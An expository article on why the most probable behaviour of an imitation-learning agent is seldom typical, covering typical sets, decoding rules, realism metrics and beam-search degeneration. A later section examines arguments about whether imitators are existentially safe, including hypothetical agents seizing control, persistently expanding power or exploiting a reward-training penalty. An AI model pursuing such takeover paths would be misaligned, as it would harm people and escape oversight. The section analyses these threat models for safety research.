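# Most probable versus typical behaviour in imitation-based agents

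## Why the most probable behaviour is seldom typical

In imitation learning, an artificial agent learns to act from records of what people did, without a score to maximise or hand-written rules. These people, called demonstrators, may be drivers whose cars logged their steering, chess players whose games are in an online database, or the writers of the text on which a language model trains. Training on the records produces an imitation policy, a model that uses everything that has happened so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. A chess policy might give one move a probability of 40%, another 25%, and divide the rest among the other legal moves. A language model does the same with tokens, which are words and pieces of words.

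Training moves these probabilities towards the demonstrators' frequencies. If drivers in a certain situation change lane three times in ten, the policy fits the records best when it gives the lane change a probability of 0.3. The probability of a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions, is the probability of the first action times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

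A policy only gives probabilities, so an agent also needs a decoding rule to turn them into actual moves or words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, treats the choice of rule as a separate decision with its own aims, because training produces a whole distribution without identifying a "best" next word. Plain sampling draws each action at random with the probability the policy gives it, while greedy choice always takes the most probable action. Of the rules Aboulalaâ compares, only plain sampling exactly reproduces the policy's distribution over whole trajectories, because it draws each step with the policy's probability and the product of those probabilities is the probability of the trajectory. Designers can also steer a policy by conditioning it on extra information, such as the demonstrator's chess rating, a goal to reach or a description of a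 person. This changes the probabilities that the decoding rule uses.

A distribution's most probable outcome, which statisticians call its mode, can be very unlike the outcomes the distribution usually produces, and for long trajectories it nearly always is. Greedy choice, which means doing whatever people would most probably do, can therefore fail to reproduce how people usually act, even though it seems suited to that aim. Better training doesn't help, because a policy that matched its demonstrators perfectly would have the same mode as they do.

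### An hour without a pause

Suppose a policy has learned from records of people at a repetitive desk job. For each minute, it gives a probability of 0.9 to continuing and 0.1 to pausing, whatever came before. Suppose also that these probabilities exactly match the people's behaviour.

In each minute, the workers are more likely to continue than to pause, so the most probable hour has no pauses. Its probability is $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.0018. The workers pause six times an hour on average, and they work without a pause in only about one hour in 560.

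A particular hour with six pauses, say in minutes 4, 11, 19, 30, 42 and 57, has probability $0.9^{54} \times 0.1^{6}$, or about 3.4 in a billion. This is roughly half a million times less probable than the unbroken hour. But there are about 50 million ways to place six pauses in sixty minutes, so about 17% of all hours have exactly six pauses.

| Pauses in the hour | Probability of one particular such hour | Number of such hours | Probability of getting any of them |
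|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 in a thousand | 1 | 0.18% |
| 3 | 2.5 in a million | 34,220 | 8.4% |
| 6 | 3.4 in a billion | about 50 million | 16.9% |
| 9 | 4.6 in a trillion | about 15 billion | 6.9% |
| 12 | 6.4 in a quadrillion | about 1.4 trillion | 0.9% |

Each extra pause divides the probability of a particular hour by nine. It also multiplies the number of possible hours with that many pauses, at first by much more than nine and later by less, so the most likely number of pauses is six. Hours with three to nine pauses have a combined probability of 87%.

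An agent that always takes this policy's most probable action predicts 90% of individual minutes correctly but never takes a break during the hour. This may not look like a fault, since the agent is more diligent than the people it learned from. For a similar reason, a policy trained on human chess games can play better than its demonstrators. In text, however, searching for the most probable passage tends to produce bland or repetitive prose.

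Simulation confirms the arithmetic. In a tutorial for the statistics software Stan, Carpenter considers 100 attempts, each with an 80% chance of success. The most probable sequence is 100 successes in a row, which is about a trillion times more probable than any particular sequence with 80 successes and 20 failures. Yet in a million simulated runs, the number of successes never exceeded 96.

The most probable outcome also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. The most probable minute-by-minute record is an hour with no pauses, but the most probable number of pauses is six. So "the agent does the most likely thing" is incomplete unless we say whether "thing" means one exact sequence or a kind of sequence.

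### Surprisal, entropy and the typical set

In information theory, the surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, $-\log_2 p$, measured in bits. A minute of continued work has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits, and a pause has about 3.32. The surprisals of successive steps add because their probabilities multiply.

Entropy is the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from the distribution. For the worker it is

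$$H = 0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits per minute.}$$

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) uses entropy to measure how uncertain an outcome is. Entropy is zero when only one outcome can occur and greatest when all outcomes are equally probable.

An hour with six pauses, the usual number, has an average surprisal of 0.469 bits per minute. The most probable hour, which has no pauses, has 0.152, which is 0.317 too low. An hour with twelve pauses is too high by the same amount, so by this measure the two are equally far from typical. Hours with no pauses are also rarer than hours with twelve, as the table shows.

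The typical set collects the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy. Formally, for sequences of $T$ steps and some tolerance $\varepsilon$, it contains every sequence $x$ for which

$$\left| -\tfrac{1}{T}\log_2 p(x) - H \right| < \varepsilon .$$

With a tolerance of 0.16 bits, the worker's typical set consists of the hours with three to nine pauses. The unbroken hour is not in it. (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, also define a stricter version for language, in which every single word and not only the average must have close to its expected surprisal.)

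Shannon proved the central result about such sets, now called the asymptotic equipartition property. However small the tolerance $\varepsilon$, once the sequences are long enough, the typical set has more than $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability and about $2^{TH}$ members. Meister and colleagues give the bounds on the number of members as $(1-\varepsilon)2^{T(H-\varepsilon)}$ and $2^{T(H+\varepsilon)}$.

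For the worker's hour, $TH$ is about 28 bits, so the formula gives $2^{28}$, or about 300 million, typical patterns of work and pause. There are $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion, conceivable patterns. The formula is only a rough guide for a sequence as short as sixty steps: the patterns with three to nine pauses number about 18 billion. These are still only about one in 65 million of the conceivable patterns, but they hold 87% of the probability.

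The property follows from the law of large numbers, which also makes the average of many dice rolls settle near 3.5. A sequence's average surprisal is an average of $T$ random quantities, one per step, and each has the entropy $H$ as its expected value, so the average settles near $H$. *Introduction to AEP*, a set of university lecture notes, proves this in a few lines for independent steps. If each member of the typical set has a probability of about $2^{-TH}$ and these probabilities add up to nearly 1, the set must have about $2^{TH}$ members.

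The most probable run, the unbroken one, stays 0.317 bits per minute below the entropy however long it lasts. The spread of real runs around the entropy shrinks with the square root of the length, from a standard deviation of about 0.12 bits per minute over one hour to about 0.04 over an eight-hour day. The unbroken run therefore falls outside the typical set, at 2.6 standard deviations below the entropy after an hour and more than seven after the day.

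The typical set leaves out the mode by definition, but including the mode would add almost no probability. A second theorem of Shannon's shows that a large number of sequences is needed even when the mode is counted first. If all sequences are listed from most to least probable, the number needed to reach a given share of the probability also grows like $2^{TH}$ for long sequences, whatever the share. In the worker's case, the list starts with the unbroken hour. The hours with five pauses or fewer number about six million, yet together they have only 44% of the probability. Reaching half takes about 25 million sequences.

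Members of the typical set are not all equally probable, though the term "equipartition" suggests they are. MacKay (2003) warns against this reading in the textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem*. A given hour with three pauses is about 530,000 times more probable than a given hour with nine, yet both are typical. Their probabilities are close only when measured in bits per step. MacKay prints fifteen random 100-step strings from a source with the worker's probabilities. Their total surprisals range from 37 to 66 bits, on either side of the entropy of 46.9 bits, while the most probable string has a surprisal of 15.2 bits.

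### When the mode is typical after all

The worker gets through five minutes without a pause 59% of the time, so the most probable behaviour is also the usual one. Over ten minutes the figure is 35%, and over an eight-hour day it is about 1 in $10^{22}$. The most probable behaviour can become rare much sooner when the probabilities are less lopsided. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. In twenty tosses, the most probable sequence, all heads, comes up 0.08% of the time, while sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads come up 53% of the time.

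Low entropy per step has the same effect as a short run. Someone who pauses in one minute out of a thousand works an unbroken hour 94% of the time. The effect depends on the total entropy $TH$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $H$ is the entropy per step. The mode's probability is at least $2^{-TH}$, because the lowest surprisal cannot exceed the average. If the whole trajectory has one bit of entropy or less, the mode occurs at least half the time. At 28 bits, the lower bound is only about 4 in a billion.

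In tasks with one right answer, the most probable output tends to be typical. In speech recognition, for example, the recording largely determines the transcript, and Aboulalaâ counts speech recognition among the tasks that suit a search for high-probability output. Meister and colleagues make a related point about single words. When the model has only a few reasonable options, the most probable words are also the typical ones. The same is probably true of a forced recapture in chess or a red light in traffic. An agent that always chooses the most probable action could therefore be representative at many individual steps and still be unrepresentative over the whole run, because people differ at the few steps where the choice is open.

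Even when a model is nearly certain of each token, a long enough sample can depart from the most probable text. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) measured the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, assigned to a passage of *Alice in Wonderland*. The model had evidently memorised the passage, with an average entropy of 0.11 bits per token and about 99% of the probability on the actual next token. They still expect text sampled from the model to depart from the book after about 100 tokens.

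### What the theorem assumes

In its standard form, the property applies to long sequences from a stationary and ergodic process. Stationary means that the probabilities may depend on what has just happened but not on the position in the sequence, so the worker is no more likely to pause in minute 50 than in minute 5. Ergodic means, roughly, that averages along one sufficiently long run agree with averages across many runs. Real behaviour often meets neither condition; for example, people tire, and games have openings and endgames.

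The most probable behaviour can also be atypical when each step depends on the previous one. Mudireddy and colleagues analyse a two-symbol source that repeats the previous symbol with probability 0.9. In the office example, this means that someone who is working tends to keep working, and someone who is pausing tends to keep pausing. The entropy is the same 0.47 bits. For someone who starts out working, the most probable hour is again unbroken work, while typical hours contain about six switches between working and pausing.

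They also prove a version that does not assume stationarity. It replaces the fixed entropy with the average of the model's entropies at each step of a particular run. The run's average surprisal approaches this average entropy as the run gets longer, provided that no token the model can produce has a vanishingly small probability. In their tests, they sampled runs of up to 10,240 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, drawing each token from the 100 most probable. In every run they plotted, the average surprisal stayed within two of their standard deviations of the average entropy.

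Some of that text was ungrammatical and repetitive, which shows that a run can be typical of the model but not of people. When the researchers scored an article from *Harper's Magazine* with the same model, its surprisal was several standard deviations too high to be typical of the model. Sampling from the typical set gives human-like behaviour only to the extent that the policy's distribution matches the demonstrators'. Meister and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the model's distribution and people's is part of why plain sampling from language models often gives incoherent text.

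Meister and colleagues point out that a language model with an end-of-text symbol cannot be ergodic if nothing can follow that symbol. There is also no long run over which averages can settle. A final ending can also make the most probable trajectory much shorter than the average one. If the worker continues with probability 0.88 in each minute, pauses with 0.10 and goes home for the day with 0.02, the average stay is about 49 minutes. But the most probable trajectory is to go home at once, with a probability of 0.02, because each further minute multiplies the probability by another factor below 1. Comparing trajectories of different lengths by their total probability therefore favours short ones, whether or not people usually stop early.

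Ergodicity also fails when the records come from several kinds of people. Shannon calls this a mixed source, in which chance picks one component at the start and the sequence follows that component's statistics indefinitely. Suppose that half the workers pause in 2% of minutes and the other half in 18%. The average is still 10%, or six pauses an hour, but only about 2% of hours now contain exactly six pauses, against 17% before, because workers in the first group usually pause less often than that and those in the second more often. Hours with no pauses are now common, at about 15%. Each run settles near the entropy of its own group, so no single typical set describes everyone. An agent with a constant 10% chance of pausing each minute would have the right average but resemble few of the workers.

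### Actions measured on a continuous scale

Steering angles and joint positions are real numbers, so we describe them with a probability density instead of the probability of an exact outcome. The standard example is the Gaussian, or bell curve, in many dimensions. Suppose a person guides a robot arm through 100 small adjustments, each with an independent Gaussian error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one millimetre. The density is highest when all 100 errors are zero. If the errors are the coordinates of a point in 100-dimensional space, this perfect movement is the point at the centre.

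When a movement consists of many independent adjustments, an agent almost never produces one close to the most probable movement. Suppose each adjustment is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one millimetre. The most probable movement sets every adjustment to its mean. With one adjustment, 68% of draws land within one millimetre of that movement. With 100, more than 99% land between 8 and 12 millimetres away, measured as straight-line distance in the 100-dimensional space of adjustments, and the chance of landing within one millimetre is about 2 in $10^{80}$.

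Carpenter explains that the chance of landing in a region is density times volume, and there is almost no volume near the centre. The density at the centre is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times the density ten millimetres out, but a ball with a radius of ten millimetres has $10^{100}$ times the volume of a ball with a radius of one millimetre. Volume has the same role here as the number of six-pause hours in the worker example. The draws therefore land in a thin shell where the drop in density balances the growth in volume.

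The length condition becomes a condition on the number of dimensions. Gelman (2020), in *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, simulated 10,000 draws from a Gaussian in ten dimensions. A typical set defined as a band around the average log-density, wide enough to include 97% of the draws, still included the mode at the centre, although no draw had a density as high as the mode's. By 100 dimensions, the mode is well outside the typical set.

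The mode of a continuous action, unlike that of the worker's minutes, depends on the scale of measurement. Gelman notes that a nonlinear change of coordinates changes the densities, and with them the typical set as he defines it. Such a change also moves the mode. If the logarithm of a driver's speed follows a standard bell curve around zero, the most probable log-speed corresponds to a speed of 1, but the density of speed itself peaks at about 0.37. Two engineers whose agents take the "most probable" action would therefore get different driving from identical demonstrations if one recorded speed and the other its logarithm. If the agents sampled their actions instead, they would drive alike.

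## Choosing what to match and how to measure it

An agent can resemble people in one respect and not in another, so designers first have to decide which respects matter. A driving agent could match people in any of these:

- single actions: in a given situation, it brakes, steers or accelerates as often as people do;
- whole trajectories: its complete journeys have the same distribution as people's;
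- visited situations: it spends the same share of its time tailgating, say, or waiting at junctions;
- outcomes: it arrives late, or hits something, as often as people do;
- the spread across people: a fleet of such agents includes cautious and hurried drivers in the same proportions as the population.

An agent that matches whole trajectories also matches situations and outcomes, because a trajectory contains both. The reverse is not true, since two drivers can arrive at the same time after very different journeys. Matching single actions produces matching trajectories only if the agent samples from its policy's probabilities and those probabilities are right given everything that has happened so far.

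Measuring how people differ from one another requires several runs from each person. Someone who drives cautiously today will probably do so tomorrow. If an agent drew a new temperament for every trip, the distribution of its individual trips could match the human one perfectly, yet no simulated driver would be consistently cautious.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, divide resemblance differently for simulated users, which are language models that play the customer while developers test an AI assistant. They check whether the simulated users behave like real ones as a population, and whether each one keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. They also check whether tests with simulated users rank the assistants in the same order as real users' reactions do. A population can look right even when its members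 do not, because the totals may not change if one simulated user drops a requirement and another invents one.

### Grouping and scale

Suppose 40% of drivers at a junction go straight, 30% turn left into the near lane and 30% turn left into the far lane. An agent that always takes the most probable action goes straight. If its designers had recorded only "straight" and "left", the same rule would make it turn left. An agent that samples goes straight 40% of the time, whichever way the actions are recorded.

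For continuous actions, the choice of scale has a similar effect, as in the example of speed and its logarithm. Sampling avoids this problem too, because a range of speeds has the same probability on either scale.

Grouping actions also affects measures of resemblance. In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recordings of a skilled player of the shooting game *Counter-Strike*. One agent was closest to the player on single actions, but a different one was closest on sequences of 16 or 32 actions (one or two seconds of play).

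### Scoring the policy's predictions

Top-1 accuracy, also called action-matching accuracy, is the share of recorded actions that were the policy's most probable action. It ignores how probable the policy made each action. In the example of the office workers, who pause in 10% of minutes, a policy that gives continuing a probability of 0.51 has an accuracy of 90%, and so do policies that give it 0.9 or 0.99. A greedy agent and a sampling agent that use the same policy also get the same score, because they have the same most probable action. Scoring the actions that the agents actually take would be worse, because the greedy agent would still match 90% of minutes, while a perfectly representative agent would match only 82% ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

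Log loss is the average surprisal of the recorded actions under the policy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 q(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $q(a_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$. Its expected value is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrators'. For the three policies above it is 0.98, 0.47 and 0.68 bits per minute, so it picks out the right one.

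The lowest possible log loss is the demonstrators' own entropy, which researchers seldom know. A loss of 0.6 bits could therefore be perfect for one group of people and poor for another. Log loss also tests the policy only on histories that people produced, whereas a running agent has to continue from its own actions. *BehaviorGPT* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a traffic model that predicts movement ten times a second can reach a low loss by copying the current step, without reasoning about other road users. Log loss normally doesn't measure the effect of decoding either. If we apply it to the greedy agent's choices, which have a probability of either 1 or 0, the first recorded pause has a probability of 0 and makes the loss infinite.

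A policy is calibrated if actions it gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated policy can still be uninformative. Suppose again that half the workers pause in 2% of minutes and half in 18%. A policy that gives every worker a 10% chance of pausing is calibrated, and so is one that gives each worker their own rate. Log loss distinguishes the two, at 0.47 bits for the first and 0.41 for the second. Calibration also describes only the policy's probabilities, not how the agent chooses actions from them, so a greedy agent can have a perfectly calibrated policy and never pause.

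### Comparing collections of runs

Other measures compare what the agent did with what people did, so they include the effects of decoding. The Wasserstein distance treats two histograms as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For pauses per hour, the greedy agent's distance from the workers is 6, because it never pauses and they pause six times on average. An agent that pauses exactly six times every hour still has a distance of 1.8, because the workers don't always pause six times.

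Pearce and colleagues used this distance on a simulated robot arm that had learned kitchen tasks from 566 human demonstrations. They compared the agents with the demonstrators on the task sequences they completed, the time they took, and the states they visited. Each comparison captures only what its histogram records, so an agent could complete the right tasks at the right times with movements that no person would make.

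The distance also depends on units. Recording one joint's position in millimetres instead of metres would give that joint a thousand times the weight. A distance of zero is not a realistic target for a finite sample. In the comparison of states, a sample of 100 human demonstrations was 0.223 away from the full set, and the best agent was 0.340 away.

Density falls when the agent visits states unlike those humans visit, and coverage falls when it misses states that humans do visit. Both measures draw a ball around each human state, just large enough to reach its tenth-nearest human neighbour. Density is the average number of balls that an agent state falls into, divided by ten. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one agent state. An agent that keeps to the most common behaviour can have high density and low coverage. When Pearce and colleagues had their agent draw 100 candidate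 actions and take the most likely one, density rose and coverage fell slightly. Neither measure accounts for the order in which the agent visits states.

MAUVE applies a similar idea to text. A language model converts human and machine-written passages into lists of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar passages by these numbers. Counting the passages in each group gives one histogram for people and one for the machine. MAUVE then computes a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both machine text that people would seldom write and human text that the machine seldom produces. It can miss differences that the language model's numbers do not capture, such as a factual error in otherwise ordinary prose. The score also depends on the number of groups and the sample size, and it describes the whole collection rather than any single passage.

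### The Waymo realism score

Waymo, a self-driving car company, runs a public contest for models that simulate road users. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realism as matching the distribution of real traffic. For each scene, an entrant's model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

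Ideally, the organisers would calculate the probability that the model gives to the recorded future, but eight seconds of traffic has too many dimensions, and entrants submit samples rather than probabilities. The score therefore breaks the future into nine measurements. Four measure speed and acceleration, in a straight line and in turning. Three involve other road users (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two involve the map (distance to the road edge and leaving the road).

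For each measurement, the scoring program builds a histogram from the 32 simulated futures and looks up the probability of the recorded value $x_t$ at each time step. It then averages the logarithms over the $T$ steps and converts the result back to a likelihood:

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \hat p(x_t)\right).$$

The final score is a weighted average over measurements and scenes. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of the other measurements. In *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) report that by 2025 these two made up half the score and the organisers had added a measurement for running red lights.

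Unlike top-1 accuracy, the Waymo score can detect an agent that always does the most probable thing. Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied futures from one model scored 11% better than 32 copies of its most probable future.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes the score as a tractable approximation to the likelihood of the full trajectory. The approximation treats the time steps as interchangeable, so it loses the order of events. Braking and then accelerating can give the same histogram of speeds as accelerating and then braking. Pooling the time steps this way is also why 32 exact copies of the recorded future scored only 0.722 in 2023. The program also scores each measurement separately, so it can miss unrealistic combinations, such as a normal speed in the wrong place.

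An agent loses points for avoiding the collisions in the recorded data, even though some of them are probably labelling errors. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an analysis of a hypothetical driver identical to people except that it never collides or leaves the road. It would score 0.72, against 0.82 for one that reproduces these events. An agent can also score well while colliding too often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, collided more and completed fewer of its tasks than agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves.

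A good score is also weaker evidence when developers have trained on it. Pei and colleagues used the score as a reward and ranked first on the 2025 leaderboard with 0.7858, just ahead of similar models trained without that reward.

### Human judges and the surprisal test

In a discrimination test, judges see recordings of people and of agents and say which is which. If they are right only half the time, they can't tell the two apart. The test can expose faults that nobody thought to measure, but its result depends on who judges and how much they see. An agent that replays the same ordinary six-pause hour forever would fool a judge who sees only one hour, but a judge who sees two would immediately notice the repetition.

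The total variation distance $\delta$ between two distributions sets an exact limit on how well any judge can tell them apart. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If each recording is equally likely to come from either source, the best possible judge is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}$. Real judges may do much worse, so an accuracy of 50% shows only that these judges found no difference.

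The typical set suggests an automatic test that compares a run's average surprisal under the policy with the policy's average entropy over the same steps. The two are close in almost every long run from plain sampling, as Mudireddy and colleagues found with Llama, so a long run in which they stay far apart almost certainly came from some other decoding rule. In this sense passing the test is necessary, but four ways of acting on the workers' policy show why it is not sufficient.

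| How the agent acts | Wasserstein distance from the workers, in pauses per hour | Average surprisal, in bits per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples every minute | 0 | close to 0.469 |
| Always takes the most probable action | 6.0 | 0.152 |
| Replays one hour with six pauses | 1.8 | 0.469 |
| Draws a realistic number of pauses, then takes them all at the start of the hour | 0 | close to 0.469 |

Only the greedy agent fails the surprisal test. The replaying agent passes because the test scores each run separately. The agent that takes all its pauses first passes because average surprisal under this policy depends only on the number of pauses, not their timing, even though only about one in 900,000 real six-pause hours has all six in a row. The test also relies on the policy's own probabilities, so a policy that has learned the wrong behaviour can pass if its runs are typical of that policy.

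### Planting faults to test the measures

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the measures by giving simulated users ten deliberate faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work, stopping early or favouring one assistant, and checking whether the scores fell. Four earlier sets of measures detected six, five, six and none of the ten. None of the four detected favouritism, even though favouritism changed the ranking of the assistants. One set almost always gave a higher score to the population that approved broken work.

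Errors can also cancel out in a population's statistics. The simulated users already talked for longer than real people, so cutting their conversations short moved the statistics closer to the real ones, even though the users now left before checking the work. The researchers' own set of measures, which combines their three levels, detected all ten faults, but they designed it after finding these gaps and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably. Some of the signals were weak. Their best measure of individual conversations scored the early-stopping user below the unaltered one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

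### Which uses need a representative agent

An agent's behaviour needs to be representative when the agent stands in for people. If every simulated customer reacts in the most common way, a developer never finds out how the product serves an impatient customer. Some other uses don't need representative behaviour. A transcription system should return the right words, and a robot that loads a dishwasher need not drop plates as often as people do.

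The choice of what to match also matters when a model of human behaviour is used as a training partner. Pearce and colleagues note that an AI system that works with people has to respond well to everything they might plausibly do. If it practises with a model that always makes the most common move, it never learns from that partner how to respond to the others.

A third use is in an argument about safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very poorly. Training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so it would very probably not do this.

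If people would do something with probability $p$, an agent that samples from a distribution within total variation distance $\delta$ of theirs does it with probability at most $p + \delta$. But $\delta$ has to be extremely small. At 0.01, the best possible judge could tell the agent from a person only 50.5% of the time, yet the bound would still allow a 1% chance of catastrophe. The argument therefore also needs reasons to think that the remaining errors are harmless. Cohen and Hutter give some by rebutting six accounts of how an imitator could go wrong, most of which involve a subroutine that takes over the imitator for its own ends.

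### Does the safety argument cover a greedy agent?

Cohen and Hutter describe a network that gives probabilities to actions, but they do not specify how the agent chooses among them. The method matters because a greedy agent can do things that no human has done, even when its policy is perfect. In the office example, a person works an eight-hour day without a pause about once in $10^{22}$ days. All the people who have ever lived have lived fewer than $10^{17}$ days in total, so we should expect that nobody has done it. The greedy agent does it every day, which makes it easy to distinguish from a person. So even if no human has ever done something, a greedy imitator might still do it.

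This doesn't make the greedy agent likely to seize power. It would need a path to power on which every step is the most common human choice at that point, and most people would presumably refuse somewhere along the way. In this respect greedy choice may be safer than sampling, which reproduces rare people as well as common ones. If one run in a million ends in an attempt at mass murder, a million independent runs have a 63% chance of including at least one such attempt.

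The greedy agent is more worrying when each step is ordinary and only the persistence is unusual. Suppose the head of a growing company has a 90% chance each year of choosing to expand further. Only about 4% of such people would expand for thirty years in a row, but a greedy agent would expand every year. It could then reach situations that no demonstrator ever faced, so its policy would have no records of what people do there. Ruling this out requires a separate argument about the path the greedy agent follows, because that path may be unsafe even if typical human behaviour is safe.

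Other replies apply to sampling agents too. When Grilo (2024) posted part of the paper on a forum under its own title, Matthew Barnett objected that people may have failed to take control of humanity only because they couldn't. If so, history is weak evidence of what an imitator with much greater abilities would do. Barnett still thinks imitation is probably safe, because it is unlikely to produce such abilities. Grilo answered that few people want ever more power, since extra wealth adds less and less to their happiness, and that a good imitator would share this restraint. Barnett doubted this, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. If he is right, a sampling agent would take the money about as often as people would, while a greedy agent would do whatever most people would do. Geoffrey Miller added that some people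 want human extinction, so safety depends on whom the agent imitates.

David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a different worry, that because people plan, a good imitator should learn something close to a planning process. In Cohen and Hutter's version of this argument, it might then be simpler for the imitator to pursue a goal optimally than as a person would. They reply that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure a result, so an imitator capable enough to be dangerous could tell the two apart.

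Their conclusion covers only agents that purely imitate. Many language models start as imitators and are then trained for reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard. In unfamiliar situations, a cautious predictor assigns some probability to actions that its demonstrators would never take, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit those actions with little penalty.

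## What a search for the most probable output returns

Greedy choice does not always produce the most probable trajectory, because a likely first step can lead to a point where every continuation is unlikely. Finding the mode takes a search over whole trajectories. Researchers have studied such searches mostly in text, where the searches that found more probable outputs often returned worse text.

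### Greedy choice, beam search and exact search

Suppose a model replies to "Can you come on Friday?" It gives the first word "I" a probability of 0.5 and "Yes" 0.4. After "I", the most probable next word is "can", with 0.3. After "Yes", the reply ends with probability 0.6. Greedy choice starts with "I can", and any reply that starts this way has a probability of at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the complete reply "Yes" has 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

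Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial outputs at once. In the version that Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) set out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty output.
2. Extend every unfinished output by each possible next token, and multiply its probability by that token's.
3. Keep the $n$ most probable results, finished or not, and drop the rest. The number $n$ is the beam size.
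4. Repeat until the most probable output in the beam is a finished one.

With a beam of two, the search keeps both "I" and "Yes" after the first step and returns "Yes" after the second. A beam of one is the same as greedy choice.

Beam search can still miss the mode because it never returns to an output it has dropped. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search always finds the mode, but it is too slow for everyday use. Each added token lowers an output's probability, so once the search has found the finished reply "Yes" at 0.24, it can discard every unfinished reply below 0.24. It then explores the remaining replies one branch at a time until none are left.

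### What better search found

Stahlberg and Byrne ran all three searches on a neural system translating 2,169 English sentences into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. The BLEU score in the table measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
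| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The system translated well only because its usual search failed to find the most probable output. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, that output was almost always empty. A larger, highly tuned system did better, but its most probable output was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

A beam search can miss the empty translation even when it is the most probable output. Suppose the model gives ending immediately a probability of 1 in 2,000. Dozens of opening words may be more probable than that, so a beam of ten drops the empty translation at the first step. Twenty words later, the best full translation may have a probability of one in a million, but the search no longer has the empty translation to compare it with.

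A wider beam is more likely to keep the empty translation and other very short ones. Translation researchers call the resulting loss of quality the beam search curse. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a system whose BLEU score peaked at a beam width of ten, and wider beams produced translations that were too short.

In open-ended text, the search tends to return repetition. For *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Greedy choice fell into repetition in 73.7% of passages and a beam of 16 in 28.9%, compared with 0.28% for human text and 0.22% for plain sampling. The model's probability of repeating a phrase rose with each repetition. With a beam of 64 or more, the search tended to return an empty passage.

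Text from the beam of 16 had an average surprisal of about 0.6 bits per token, compared with 3.6 for human text. The search had therefore succeeded in finding text far more probable than the human text. Plain samples were less probable than human text, at 4.5 bits per token.

Short outputs can't explain all of this. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, compared GPT-2 continuations that were all 30 tokens long. People's ratings rose with the model's probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap. Ratings peaked at a total surprisal of about 84 bits, or 2.8 bits per token. For one prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation that mostly repeated the prompt was about $10^{26}$ times as probable as a sensible one. Yet all the continuations more probable than those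 at the peak made up less than 0.5% of the model's samples, so an agent that samples would seldom produce one.

### Looping in reasoning models

The problem faded as models grew and their training data improved, but it came back with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more probable, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy choice.

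Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Harder problems produced more loops. Under greedy decoding, one small model looped 51% of the time on harder problems and 13% on easier ones. The loops mostly disappeared at higher temperatures.

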